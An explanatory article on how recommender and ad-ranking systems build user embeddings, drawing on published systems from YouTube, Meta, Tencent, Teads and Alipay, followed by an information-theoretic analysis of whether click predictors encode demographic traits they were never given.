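# Latent user models inside recommender and ad-ranking systems

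## What do recommenders and ad rankers predict, and what is a user embedding?

A recommender chooses and orders the items a person sees on a website or in an app, such as the videos on a home page, the posts in a feed or the products under a search box. An ad ranker does the same for advertisements. Both usually rely on predictions. A click predictor estimates the probability that a user will click on each candidate item if it appears, and the system puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. Ad rankers also weight the predictions by price. Some systems use much the same methods to predict purchases, likes or minutes of viewing instead.

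To do this for millions of people, the model needs a compact description of each one, which in most systems is a list of numbers called the user embedding. Training produces these numbers from the record of what people clicked and what they ignored. The latent user model is the information about a person stored in those numbers and the rest of the model's weights, rather than in named fields such as "age". Researchers want to know how much information it contains, and whether training on clicks rewards a system for changing what people want.

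### The training data

Recommenders and ad rankers learn from a log. Each time the system shows someone an item, it records the user, the item, the time, the item's position on the page, and whether the user clicked. *Parallel Matrix Factorization for Binary Response* (Khanna, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) uses logs like this from Yahoo, where a recommender picked four article links for a panel on the front page. It codes a click as 1 and a view without a click as 0. The paper's largest dataset had 8 million users and a billion rows.

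The log is like a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the cells are blank because each user sees only a few of the items, and the model predicts a probability for each blank cell. Clicks are rare, so few of the filled cells hold a 1, which marks a click, and this makes the probabilities harder to estimate accurately.

A click is also weaker evidence than a rating. Researchers call star ratings explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. They call clicks, purchases, searches and mouse movements implicit feedback because they have to guess the opinion from behaviour. A 0 in the log might mean that the person disliked the item or was looking at something else. Some datasets have no zeros and list only the items people chose. In that case, researchers usually pick random items the user never chose and label those 0.

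Another problem is that the log covers only what an earlier version of the system showed. *UGR* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking system behind a recommendation feed on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. According to the paper, the system's logged lists reflect both what users like and what the old ad policy favoured, including how much advertisers bid at the time. Without a correction, a model that fits such a log perfectly learns partly about users and partly about the earlier system. *UGR* corrects for this with an extra network that absorbs the effect of past ad prices during training and is removed before the model goes live.

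### How a prediction and a bid pick the winning ad

Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, give the standard formula in their account of ad ranking at eBay. The value of showing an ad once is the probability that the user takes the paid-for action, multiplied by what the platform earns if that happens. For an advertiser who pays per click:

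$$\text{expected revenue} = P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown}) \times \text{bid}$$

When a seller pays only if the item sells, the platform's expected revenue from the ad is the probability of a sale, times the price, times the share of the price the seller agreed to pay.

Suppose advertiser A bids $2 per click and the predictor estimates a 1% chance that a user will click its ad. Showing A's ad is worth 2 cents. Advertiser B bids only 50 cents, but the same user has a predicted 5% chance of clicking its ad, so B's ad is worth 2.5 cents and B wins. For another user, with a predicted 1% chance of clicking either ad, A wins even though the bids haven't changed.

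The price B pays depends on the auction rules. Taobao uses a generalised second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have kept its position. Under that rule, B would pay 40 cents a click, because 40 cents times 5% equals A's 2 cents. On Taobao, ads also compete with ordinary products, with about a thousand candidates per request. The system gives every candidate a recommendation score and adds a bonus for ads, proportional to the predicted click rate times the bid. An ad that suits the user poorly can still be selected if its bonus is large enough.

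The big American platforms publish less detail, but they use similar inputs. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists the bid, the expected click-through rate, the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. Google recalculates Ad Rank at every search. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an auction that combines the bid with the probability of the outcome the advertiser has chosen as a goal. An advertiser who chooses app installs reaches people who are more likely to install apps.

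Predictions can also enter the score through the bid. Many advertisers now give the platform a target, such as a maximum cost per sale, instead of a price per click, and software sets their bids. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) models such software as setting each bid from the platform's predicted click and purchase rates for that user. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026), the full score for campaigns that aim at sales value is a bidding parameter multiplied by three predictions about one person and one ad: click rate, purchase rate and spending.

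### Matrix factorisation

Large platforms now often build these forecasts with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, but an older and much simpler method that the Netflix Prize made famous contains the main idea. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released more than 100 million star ratings by about 500,000 customers on 17,000 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions had 10% less error than Netflix's own. The ratings filled a little over 1% of a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film.

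Earlier recommenders often filled in the blanks with guesses before analysing the table, which took a lot of computation and could distort the data. In December 2006 Simon Funk published a simple procedure that learned from the known ratings alone, and it became popular. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explained the approach in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* while their team was leading the competition. Their winning entries for the yearly progress prizes blended more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of this method. By 2013 most recommenders used it as a building block, according to *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013).

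The method gives each user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers in the Netflix period. The score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

$$s_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_f p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

This approach assumes, as *Recommender Systems* (2023) spells out, that a small number of hidden factors can describe people's interests, so people with similar tastes end up with similar vectors. Most versions also include a separate number for each item's general popularity and each user's generosity. Koren and colleagues give the example of a film that gets half a star more than the 3.7-star average and a viewer, Joe, who rates everything 0.3 stars low. The estimate for Joe is 3.9 stars before any dot product, so the vectors only need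 to account for what is particular about Joe and this film.

For star ratings, training looks for the vectors that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. For clicks the model first has to turn the score into a probability, which it does with the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0. With $y = 1$ for a click and $y = 0$ for no click, the penalty for one row of the log is

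$$-y \ln \sigma(s_{ui}) - (1-y)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(s_{ui})\bigr)$$

so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, write out the step that reduces this penalty:

$$p_u \leftarrow p_u - \eta\,\bigl[(\sigma(s_{ui}) - y)\,q_i + \lambda p_u\bigr]$$

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \eta\,\bigl[(\sigma(s_{ui}) - y)\,p_u + \lambda q_i\bigr]$$

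Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets a mild pull towards zero that makes the model less likely to memorise its data. The term $\sigma(s_{ui}) - y$ is the prediction error. It is negative after a click, which moves the user's vector towards the item's vector, and positive after a non-click, which moves it away. The move is bigger when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Training starts from random vectors and goes through the log many times, making one of these small corrections for each row.

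### One update by hand

This example uses vectors with only two numbers, leaves out the pull towards zero, and has a step size of 0.5. The user's vector is (0.2, 0.1) and the item's is (1.0, −0.5). The score is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.15, which the logistic function turns into a click probability of 0.537.

The user clicks. The error is 0.537 − 1 = −0.463, so the update adds 0.5 × 0.463 ≈ 0.231 times the item's vector to the user's vector:

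$$(0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.231 \times (1.0,\ -0.5) \approx (0.431,\ -0.016)$$

With the new user vector, the score is about 0.44 and the click probability is about 0.61. The same step also makes a small correction to the item's vector, which barely changes that probability. If the user had ignored the item, the same rule would have produced a user vector of (−0.069, 0.234) and a click probability of about 0.45.

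The click also changes predictions for items the user has never seen. Suppose another item has the vector (0.9, −0.6) because most of the people who clicked it also clicked the first item. The predicted probability that this user will click it rises from 0.53 to 0.60, with no direct evidence. This makes the method useful even though 99% of the table is blank.

### What the numbers in the vector mean

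The log in this example contained a user number, an item number and a click, but no age, gender, income, mood or other trait. No one decided what the first or second number in the user's vector should stand for.

The individual numbers can't have a fixed meaning, because rotating all the user and item vectors together gives an equally good solution, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) note in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. A quarter turn changes the user vector above from (0.2, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.2) and the item vector from (1.0, −0.5) to (0.5, 1.0). Every number changes, but the score is still 0.15. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves the same property for a related class of models and advises readers to look at predictions and structural relationships rather than specific coordinate values.

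The measured similarity of two vectors can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Steck and colleagues at Netflix studied cosine similarity, a common measure that compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Under one standard way of penalising large values in training, the coordinates can be stretched or shrunk without changing any prediction, but doing so changes the similarities. In the most extreme case, every item is similar only to itself. Penalising the user vectors and item vectors separately, as in the update above, removes the problem, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting similarities are the most meaningful ones.

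A direction in the vector space can match something a person would recognise, but someone has to find the match after the model is trained. Koren and colleagues plotted films along the two strongest dimensions of the Netflix data. Lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience were at one end of the first dimension, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads were at the other. The model learned these dimensions from ratings alone.

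Unlike this example, many real systems use declared facts. The Yahoo model could take in a user's age and gender, which gave it a reasonable first guess at the vector of a new user with no clicks. Plain matrix factorisation stores one vector per user, but the vector may also be the output of a neural network that reads such features. In either case, finding a user's age in the embedding may show only that somebody entered it, so the interesting cases are those where the system was never given the age.

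The dot product still works well. Rendle and colleagues compared it with a popular alternative that used a neural network to combine the two vectors. The task, on a standard set of film ratings, was to place a film the user had watched among the top ten of 101 candidates. The well-tuned dot product did this for 72.9% of users and the neural version for 70.9%. The dot product also takes much less computation to run, since fast search methods can find the highest dot products among millions of items in a few milliseconds.

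### Engagement, probes and time horizons

Engagement means the measured user responses that a model is trained to predict. Meta's list for advertisers includes link clicks, likes, comments, shares and watching a video for a certain time. Engagement is sometimes a poor proxy for value. Khanna and colleagues mention that articles with salacious titles often got extremely high click rates at Yahoo, so human editors chose a pool of 30 to 40 articles and the model could pick only from those.

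A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to test whether an attribute can be predicted from an embedding. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, for example, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) trained probes for gender and age group on the user vectors of a film recommender. In their data 71.7% of the users were men, so a probe that gets 72% right on gender barely improves on guessing "man" for every user.

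Myopic training rewards a model only for the next response, while long-horizon training rewards it for the sum of responses over many future steps. The click penalty above is myopic because each row counts once, and if an item changes what the user will click next month, the row's penalty omits that effect. Kocher and Arun faced a similar choice when they scored eBay auctions, where each new bid raises the price for later bidders. They counted only the revenue from the next showing of an item, and noted that a fuller treatment would model all the remaining showings until the auction closed.

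## What do large platforms now compute about each user?

In matrix factorisation, the user vector is useful only inside one click predictor. Several of the largest platforms now instead use one large model to summarise each person's history. They store the summary in a fast database, where many smaller models look it up when ranking items. Engineers at YouTube, Meta, Tencent and the advertising company Teads have published accounts of their systems, and YouTube's is among the most detailed.

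### How YouTube summarises a viewer

*TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that YouTube runs about once a day for each user. The model produces both a user embedding of 1,152 numbers and a set of 40 short codes for kinds of video the person may watch next.

The input is a sequence of tokens, the small units in which a language model reads text. To represent videos as tokens, YouTube computes a string of eight codes from each video's content. The first code identifies a broad region of the catalogue, and each later code narrows it. Each code has 2,048 possible values. Similar videos tend to share their first few codes, and TokenMinds keeps only the first four, so it represents kinds of video rather than individual videos.

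Each watch becomes six tokens. One marks the video as long or short, four are the content codes, and the last encodes other details, such as how long the person watched and on what sort of device. The sequence contains the person's latest few thousand watches in order, interspersed with their 50 latest searches. The searches are plain text, which the model can process alongside the video codes because it is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that engineers trained further on the codes. A newer version of the model uses a single token for each watch or search, so several times as much history fits in the sequence.

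The first half of the network, the encoder, processes the whole sequence and produces a vector for each token, and each vector depends on all the other tokens. Pooling these vectors, for instance by averaging them, gives the user embedding. The second half, the decoder, uses the vectors from before pooling to generate likely future watches, each represented as a string of four codes. A search procedure keeps 40 of the most probable strings as the user tokens.

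Liu and colleagues wanted both outputs because a single vector blends a person's interests. If someone watches chess and welding, one vector has to represent both, but the tokens can list them separately.

### What YouTube trains the model to predict

TokenMinds builds a training example by splitting a person's history at some moment. Everything before the split is input, and the watches in the following 24 hours are candidates for the target. Most models of this type learn to predict the next item, but TokenMinds samples up to 15 watches from that 24-hour window, in proportion to an engagement reward that combines several signals of user satisfaction.

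Suppose a person watches three videos that day, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. The first draw picks the first video 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. The general form of the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(w_i) \sum_{j=1}^{4} \log P\bigl(c_{i,j} \mid \text{history},\ \text{earlier targets and codes}\bigr)$$

where $w_i$ is a target watch, $r(w_i)$ its reward and $c_{i,j}$ the $j$-th of its four codes. One could sample the watches evenly and multiply each by its reward. YouTube lets the sampling do that job and then sets every $r$ in the formula to 1.

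The user tokens therefore forecast the watches that YouTube counts as valuable, rather than all watches equally. A video that someone opened and quickly abandoned will probably have a low reward, so it rarely becomes a target. The paper doesn't give the reward's formula. The model is still predicting what people did under the existing recommender. Unlike the reinforcement learning that some platforms use, its penalty has no term for how a recommendation affects people later.

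Liu and colleagues found that training the model to predict watches up to a day ahead, rather than only the next watch, improved its predictions. Its ten best guesses included the right four codes for a randomly chosen watch from the coming day in 21.0% of cases, against 18.9% for the version trained only on the next watch. It was also better at predicting the final watch in a person's history, at 29.1% against 27.8%. Using all eight codes per video made both results considerably worse, which suggests that fine detail about individual videos makes it harder to learn a person's general interests.

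### From the database to the rankers

Running TokenMinds takes about a third of a second per user, too slow to do while someone waits for a page, so YouTube stores the results and refreshes them every 24 hours. Its other systems read from the store 1.44 million times a second and find a valid entry 96.4% of the time. If an entry is missing or out of date, the system computes a new one in the background.

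The rankers for the home page, the suggestions beside a playing video and Shorts, YouTube's short videos, all read from this store, as do some of the models that pick the initial candidates. Each ranker learns its own vector for each user token. In an early trial on Shorts, engineers gave the ranker fixed vectors, each averaged from the content of all videos with that token's codes, and saw no clear benefit. When the ranker could learn its own vectors, a measure of satisfied engagement rose by 0.22%. Some rankers average the 40 tokens, while others weight them by their relevance to the candidate, so that a chess token counts for more when the candidate is a chess video.

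The learned vectors add many parameters to the ranker, and these could have produced the gain without the tokens. Liu and colleagues tested this offline on the ranker for suggested videos, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The extra parameters alone left AUC at 0.7539. Adding the user tokens raised it to 0.7546, so the tokens seem to be responsible for the gain.

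YouTube already had a good user model. It was also a sequence model, but it stored learned vectors for individual videos, about 10 billion parameters in total, and trained on roughly 20 times as many examples a day as the new one. The home page ranker already used the older model's output and the new dense embedding. In live experiments, adding the user tokens increased watch time by another 0.10% and satisfied engagement by 0.11%. These percentages are small, but YouTube has billions of users.

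With both the dense embedding and the tokens in place, keeping the older model made no measurable difference on the home page or beside playing videos. The dense embedding alone couldn't replace the older model, because satisfied engagement beside playing videos fell by 0.04% when engineers removed that model and left out the tokens. Liu and colleagues report that TokenMinds has served all of YouTube's traffic worldwide for over nine months, although they date its use in the main rankers to early 2026 in their conclusion.

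In one check, they split each of 1,000 users' histories into two halves by alternating watches, and computed an embedding from each half. Given one half, the nearest embedding among the other halves belonged to the same person 92% to 94% of the time. When they compared the older half of each history with the newer half, the right person was among the ten nearest matches about 80% to 83% of the time. So the embedding contains something persistent and fairly individual, but the test can't identify what it is. It could be a taste for certain subjects, and a person's language alone might rule out many of the other users. Picking one person out of 1,000 is also far easier than picking one out of billions.

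### Meta's user models for ads

Ad rankers have even less time per decision, since they score many candidate ads within milliseconds. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta splits the work. A large user model compresses a history of clicks, ad views and purchases into 2,048 numbers, using more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the ranker does. The ranker looks up the stored vector, adds a short record of recent activity, and scores each ad.

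Meta usually updates the vector when the person converts, meaning that they buy something or take another action an advertiser wanted, rather than on a fixed schedule. With a history of 1,000 events, an even split of ad views and conversions gave better predictions than either kind alone. Conversions carry more information, but they are so rare that a history made up only of conversions would include older purchases that may no longer reflect what the person wants.

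In live tests, the system raised conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels by 4.3%, a gain Xiong and colleagues value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), an engineering post from August, reports more recent total increases in conversions of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Those totals include the effects of other model improvements, so they don't show how much the user vector contributes.

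The large user model runs before anyone knows which ads will compete for the person's attention, so it can't search the history for evidence about a specific product, such as running shoes. Xiong and colleagues found that, for the same added computation, lengthening the history helped the user model less than half as much as it helped a ranker that received the candidate ad as input. Their explanation is that only signals relevant to many different ads remain after the model compresses the history. If they are right, this design favours broad, lasting facts about a person over narrow ones.

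Meta also keeps old summaries of each user. *Memento* (2026) describes a system for Meta's ads that makes daily embeddings of 64 to 256 numbers from about 40 sources and keeps them for a year. When ranking ads, the system retrieves the past embeddings that best match the person's current state or the ad being ranked. A purchase last December might therefore affect the ranking this December, even if the person's recent activity shows nothing similar.

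### Tencent and Teads

Tencent, the owner of the messaging app Weixin, takes its user summary from a different part of the network. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LFM4Ads*, start with a user vector and an item vector, as in matrix factorisation, but their model then passes both through further layers that combine them. The output of those layers represents a pair: this person with this ad. Storing one for every possible pair would be hopeless, so Tencent keeps a running average for each user:

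$$\mathrm{CR}(u) \leftarrow \beta(t)\,\mathrm{CR}(u) + \bigl(1-\beta(t)\bigr)\,\mathrm{CR}(u,i)$$

Here $\mathrm{CR}(u,i)$ is the new pair representation, $\mathrm{CR}(u)$ is the user's average, and $t$ is the time since the last update. The weight $\beta$ is close to 1 for a user who was active a moment ago, so the influence of earlier interactions fades slowly. After a long absence, $\beta$ is close to 0 and the latest interaction dominates the average. In an offline test with $\beta$ fixed at 0.99, each new interaction supplied 1% of the average, and its influence halved after about 69 more interactions.

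An existing ranker at Tencent can use the average to scale its own features up or down, a new ranker can start from a copy of the large model's layers, and a small retrieval model can match the average directly against item vectors. The system has been live since the last quarter of 2024, and Jiang and colleagues credit it with a 2.45% rise in the value of goods sold through the platform's ads.

Teads has much less data about each user. It bids for ad space on other companies' websites, where people don't log in and many decline tracking. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (Vernier, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) uses at most each user's last 16 events, and the database deletes events after seven days. Each event records only the publisher, the advertiser and whether the person saw the ad, clicked it or converted.

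The model first learns to fill in the 30% of tokens hidden from each browsing history, much as early language models learned to fill gaps in sentences. It also learns to give similar vectors to two halves of one person's history, split at a random point, and to keep those vectors distinct from those of the 1,023 other people in the batch. Engineers then fine-tune the model to predict clicks, remove the part that outputs the click probability, and export each user's vector.

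The vector improved Teads's click ranker by 1.35% on relative information gain, which measures how much better a model's probabilities are than always guessing the average rate. It also brought a 1.20% improvement in a model that predicts whether a bid will win its auction, although the vector was not trained on auctions. In a week of live traffic, the click rate rose by 2.13%.

A good part of what Teads calls a user representation describes the page and the ad. For people with no history, the input contains only the current publisher, advertiser and event type, and the vector still improved click prediction by 0.99%, against 1.62% for people with a history. The auction gain could also come partly from the page and the ad, so it doesn't prove that the vector captures how much a person is worth to rival advertisers. Vernier and colleagues don't break down that gain by length of history.

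### One representation, many uses

Before these papers, Meta's engineers were already sharing user vectors through SUM, a system that Xiong and colleagues say supplied hundreds of models. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for building user models separately from the rankers. A company can run the heavy computation once and use the result in every ranker. The user model can learn from activity across several products, which may not be available to a ranker for one product. And when someone improves the user model, other teams get the improvement without redesigning their own systems.

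Mosaic is a collection of such models for Meta's recommenders. On one product it supplies 37 embeddings per user. Some come from running totals, such as average likes per day, and others from the order of events, such as a move from mixed martial arts videos to wrestling and then jiu-jitsu. As the collection grew, each new embedding added less, because it mostly repeated what the others already contained. Zheng and colleagues responded with a penalty for resembling the existing embeddings:

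$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\bigl(e^{\text{new}},\, e_k^{\text{old}}\bigr)$$

Training pushes the new vector to predict engagement from information about the person that the other $K$ vectors don't capture. It also uses combinations of actions, so liking and commenting on a post is treated differently from only liking it. Engineers can feed the finished embeddings to models that choose candidates, rank them or enforce the platform's rules.

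The main change from matrix factorisation is the standard for a good vector. A shared vector has to be useful to models with different targets, including some that didn't exist when engineers trained it, whereas a vector inside one click predictor only has to make that predictor's scores accurate. Jiang and colleagues saw some sign of this in their offline tests, where the best representations for other rankers came from the middle layers of the network. They suggest that the deepest layers had become too specialised in the original task.

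Alipay, the Chinese payment app, has taken reuse furthest. *Query as Anchor* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that processes 90 days of a user's payments, searches, installed apps and activity inside Alipay. Engineers add a question in ordinary language at the end of this data, and the model produces an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that depends on both the user and the question. Alipay refreshes the embeddings daily for hundreds of millions of users.

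One user representation was used to choose when to make automated phone calls about a cash loan. The share of people who drew on the loan rose by 12.5%, and the average balance owed rose by 5.3%, compared with calling at fixed times or following simple rules. Another application helped predict who would fall behind on their debts. Such representations can affect whether a person gets credit as well as what they see on a screen.

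### What the companies have not reported

None of the papers from YouTube, Meta, Tencent and Teads reports a probe for age, gender, personality, mood or any other personal trait. The engineers measured prediction error, clicks, watch time, sales, speed and computing cost because they needed those results to launch a product. Zheng and colleagues also ranked Mosaic's embeddings against more than 20,000 other inputs to a ranker and found them in the top 2%. This shows that the embeddings are useful to the ranker, but not whether they are useful because they encode a trait such as age or an interest such as wrestling. The companies may have run trait tests and kept the results private.

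Some of these systems also take personal facts as input, so finding age with a probe would be little evidence that the model inferred it. Xiong and colleagues list demographics among the user features in Meta's ad ranking, and *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) also lists them as inputs to its user model. TokenMinds would be a better test, because Liu and colleagues describe its inputs as watches, searches, reactions and technical details like the device, and don't mention age or gender.

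User tokens might be easier to inspect than dense vectors, since anyone with access to the catalogue could look up which videos share a code. Meta (2026) describes a research project on ads that aims to represent people's interests and lifestyle, and gives human interpretation as one reason to turn embeddings into tokens. Its post includes no test of what the tokens reveal.

Alipay is a partial exception. Yuan and colleagues trained linear probes on ten yes-or-no labels from the company's own systems, including three kinds of marketing sensitivity. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.92 for sensitivity to value for money, 0.85 for brands and 0.64 for big sales. An earlier Alipay paper, *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported an AUC of 0.957 for purchasing power.

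Those scores are high, but the model had payment records and a table of structured facts about each user. When Gao and colleagues gave it only the table, it still scored 0.946 for purchasing power. The model was also explicitly trained to describe people. A language model wrote questions and answers about each user, and the embedding model learned to match the answers. For example, several expensive restaurant bills might produce the answer that the user prefers high-end dining. We can therefore infer little from Alipay's results about what a model learns about people when it is trained only to predict their clicks.

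## Why would a click predictor learn traits it was never given?

A click predictor can learn about users' ages even if its training data doesn't include them. Suppose older users click on gardening videos more often than younger ones. Each click moves a user's vector towards the video's vector, so after many clicks the older users' vectors will on average lie closer to the gardening videos' vectors. Someone who knew a few users' ages could then use the vectors to guess the other users' ages better than chance.

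That sounds plausible, but it doesn't establish how strongly a trait has to affect clicks, or how good the predictor has to be, before the trait shows up in the vectors. Resheff and colleagues, who probed film recommenders for gender and age, also tried to prove that such traits unavoidably leak into the vectors.

### The leakage theorem

Their theorem uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. For an event with probability $p$ it is

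$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A click that happens 1% of the time has only 0.081 bits, because "no click" is nearly always the right guess.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If $v$ is the outcome (click or no click) and $d$ is a trait such as age group, then $I(v;d) = H(v) - H(v|d)$, where $H(v|d)$ is the average uncertainty about the click that remains once we know the trait. The mutual information is zero when $v$ and $d$ are independent.

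With $\hat v$ for the model's prediction, the theorem is

$$I(v;\hat v) > H(v|d) \;\Rightarrow\; I(\hat v; d) > 0$$

If the prediction's information about the outcome exceeds the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the trait is known, the prediction must carry some information about the trait.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the prediction and the trait were independent. They would then be two clues with no overlap, and together they would supply at least as much information about the click as the sum of what each supplies alone. Under the theorem's condition, that sum is greater than $H(v|d) + I(v;d)$, which is just $H(v)$, the total uncertainty about the click. No set of clues can remove more uncertainty than there is, so the prediction and the trait can't be independent. (The published proof has an equals sign where "at least" belongs, but the conclusion still holds.)

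The second step is to show that if the prediction $\hat v$ contains information about demographics $d$, the user vector $p_u$ must too. According to the data-processing inequality, a calculation can't add information about a person that was missing from its input. For a fixed item, matrix factorisation calculates the prediction from the user vector alone, so the vector contains at least as much information about demographics as the prediction does, or $I(p_u;d) \ge I(\hat v;d)$. This step fails if the ranker also receives demographics directly, as Meta's ad ranker does, because the information could then reach the prediction without passing through the vector.

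### Why the theorem rarely applies to clicks

The condition is very hard to meet. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 1.5% of the first and 0.5% of the second click on an item, so the overall rate is 1%. The click has 0.0808 bits of entropy. Knowing the user's group reduces that to 0.0789 bits, a difference of only 0.0019 bits, even though the click rates differ threefold. A click raises the probability that the user is in the first group from 50% to 75%, but clicks are rare, and a non-click lowers it only to 49.7%.

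The theorem therefore applies only to a predictor that captures about 98% of the click's entropy. Real predictors capture far less. Engineers often measure them by normalised entropy, which is the model's average penalty divided by the penalty for always predicting the overall click rate. A perfect model scores 0 and that constant guess scores 1. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Meta uses to serve billions of people. It scored 0.8626 on KuaiRand, a public dataset of responses to short videos, so its predictions removed about 14% of the uncertainty. The theorem would apply to such a predictor only if the trait alone removed more than 86% of the uncertainty about a click, and I(v;d) for a trait like age or gender is surely far smaller.

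Resheff and colleagues nevertheless add a corollary that any meaningful recommender leaks information about any user characteristic. This doesn't follow, and a counterexample is easy to build. Take 10,000 people from each group, so that 150 people in the first group click and 50 in the second. Now give everyone one of three labels:

| Label | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| "Click" | 50 people, all click | 50 people, all click |
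| "No click" | 9,850 people, none click | 9,850 people, none click |
| "Unsure" | 100 people, all click | 100 people, none click |

Each label covers equal numbers of people from the two groups, so knowing a person's label doesn't help identify their group. Yet in 99% of cases the label determines whether the person clicks, and the labels account for about 88% of the entropy in clicks, far more than Meta's model did on its task.

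No labelling that hides the group can do better in this example. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that a trait-free representation can hold at most $H(v) - \Delta \cdot H(d)$ bits of information about the outcome, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' click rates. Here the limit is 0.0808 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0708 bits, or 88% of $H(v)$. The proof assumes that the inputs determine both the click and the trait exactly, which is never true of clicks, so the limit describes an idealised case, but that case is enough to refute the corollary.

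### A simpler argument from group averages

If we predict a 50% chance of a click for everyone labeled "unsure" in the table, the average prediction is 1% in both groups, although one group clicks three times as often as the other. A model trained on clicks would normally correct this error if its inputs let it tell the groups apart, even roughly.

Suppose the model's average prediction matches the true click rate in each of two groups of users, 1.5% in one and 0.5% in the other. If the user vectors were independent of the group, anything calculated from them would have the same average in both groups. The averages differ, so the vectors must carry information about the group. The match doesn't have to be exact, since averages of 1.2% and 0.8% would lead to the same conclusion.

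A predictor can also reveal a person's group even if it predicts individual clicks poorly. One that outputs 1.5% for everyone in the first group and 0.5% for everyone in the second accounts for only 2.4% of the entropy in clicks, but its output always identifies the person's group.

Does ordinary training produce predictions that match the group rates? Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, showed that it roughly does under certain conditions, even when the trait isn't an input. They bound the average mismatch between a model's predictions and the true rates in each group:

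$$\text{mismatch} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L - L^*}{\kappa}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average penalty, $L^*$ is the penalty of the best possible predictor given the same inputs plus the trait, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the type of penalty. The comparison is with that predictor, whereas the leakage theorem in effect compares the model with perfect foresight. Most of the uncertainty about clicks is irreducible, and it raises $L$ and $L^*$ equally.

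The square root makes this bound loose when clicks are rare, but we can calculate the example directly. Any predictor with the same average for both groups falls short of $L^*$ by at least 0.0019 bits, the information the group gives about the click. Because the penalty is convex, replacing individual probabilities with group averages can only shrink the shortfall, and 0.0019 bits is the smallest shortfall possible when both groups share an average. So a predictor leaks if it falls short of the best achievable penalty by less than 2.4% of the click's entropy. The leakage theorem required it to come within that margin of perfect prediction.

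By industry standards, 2.4% is a lot. Ding and colleagues regard an improvement of 0.03% to 0.05% in normalised entropy as significant. On Meta's own data, their model beat a well-known 2018 design by only 1.4% when predicting viewing and 1.9% when predicting engagement such as shares. A model that missed a threefold difference between two large groups would forgo a larger improvement than either of these, if people's histories contained enough evidence to tell the groups apart.

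That last condition matters because, as Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt point out, the excess penalty can be large when a trait affects the outcome but is hard to infer from the inputs. For example, three recorded clicks may not be enough to place someone in either group. In general, nobody can measure how far a deployed model is from the best achievable one, so the premise needs checking on real predictions.

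They tested this on records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Removing the group variable from the inputs made calibration by group only slightly worse, so people with the same score still had similar chances of a high income whatever their group. This is evidence about incomes rather than clicks, and the remaining inputs, such as education and working hours, may be more revealing than a short click history.

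*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for all but a few neural network sizes, minimising squared error gives good calibration on every sufficiently large group that a network of a given size can identify from the inputs. The proof doesn't cover the training algorithms that engineers use, which may not find the minimum.

Ad companies have another reason to get the averages right, because they multiply click probabilities by bids. An overestimate for one group would make the system overvalue the ads it shows to that group. *Deep Ensemble Shape Calibration* (2024) describes a second model that corrects an ad predictor's over- and underestimates across many fields of the data, although it says perfect calibration is impossible in practice. I expect the group-average argument to hold for large groups with clearly different habits and become unreliable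 for small groups or small differences.

### Traits that don't affect clicks

Neither argument applies to a trait unrelated to clicks. If left-handed people click on everything at the same rates as right-handed people, the average predictions for the two groups can be identical, and the theorem's condition cannot be met. But one vector is used to predict clicks on thousands of items, so a trait can help with some of them even if it is irrelevant to most.

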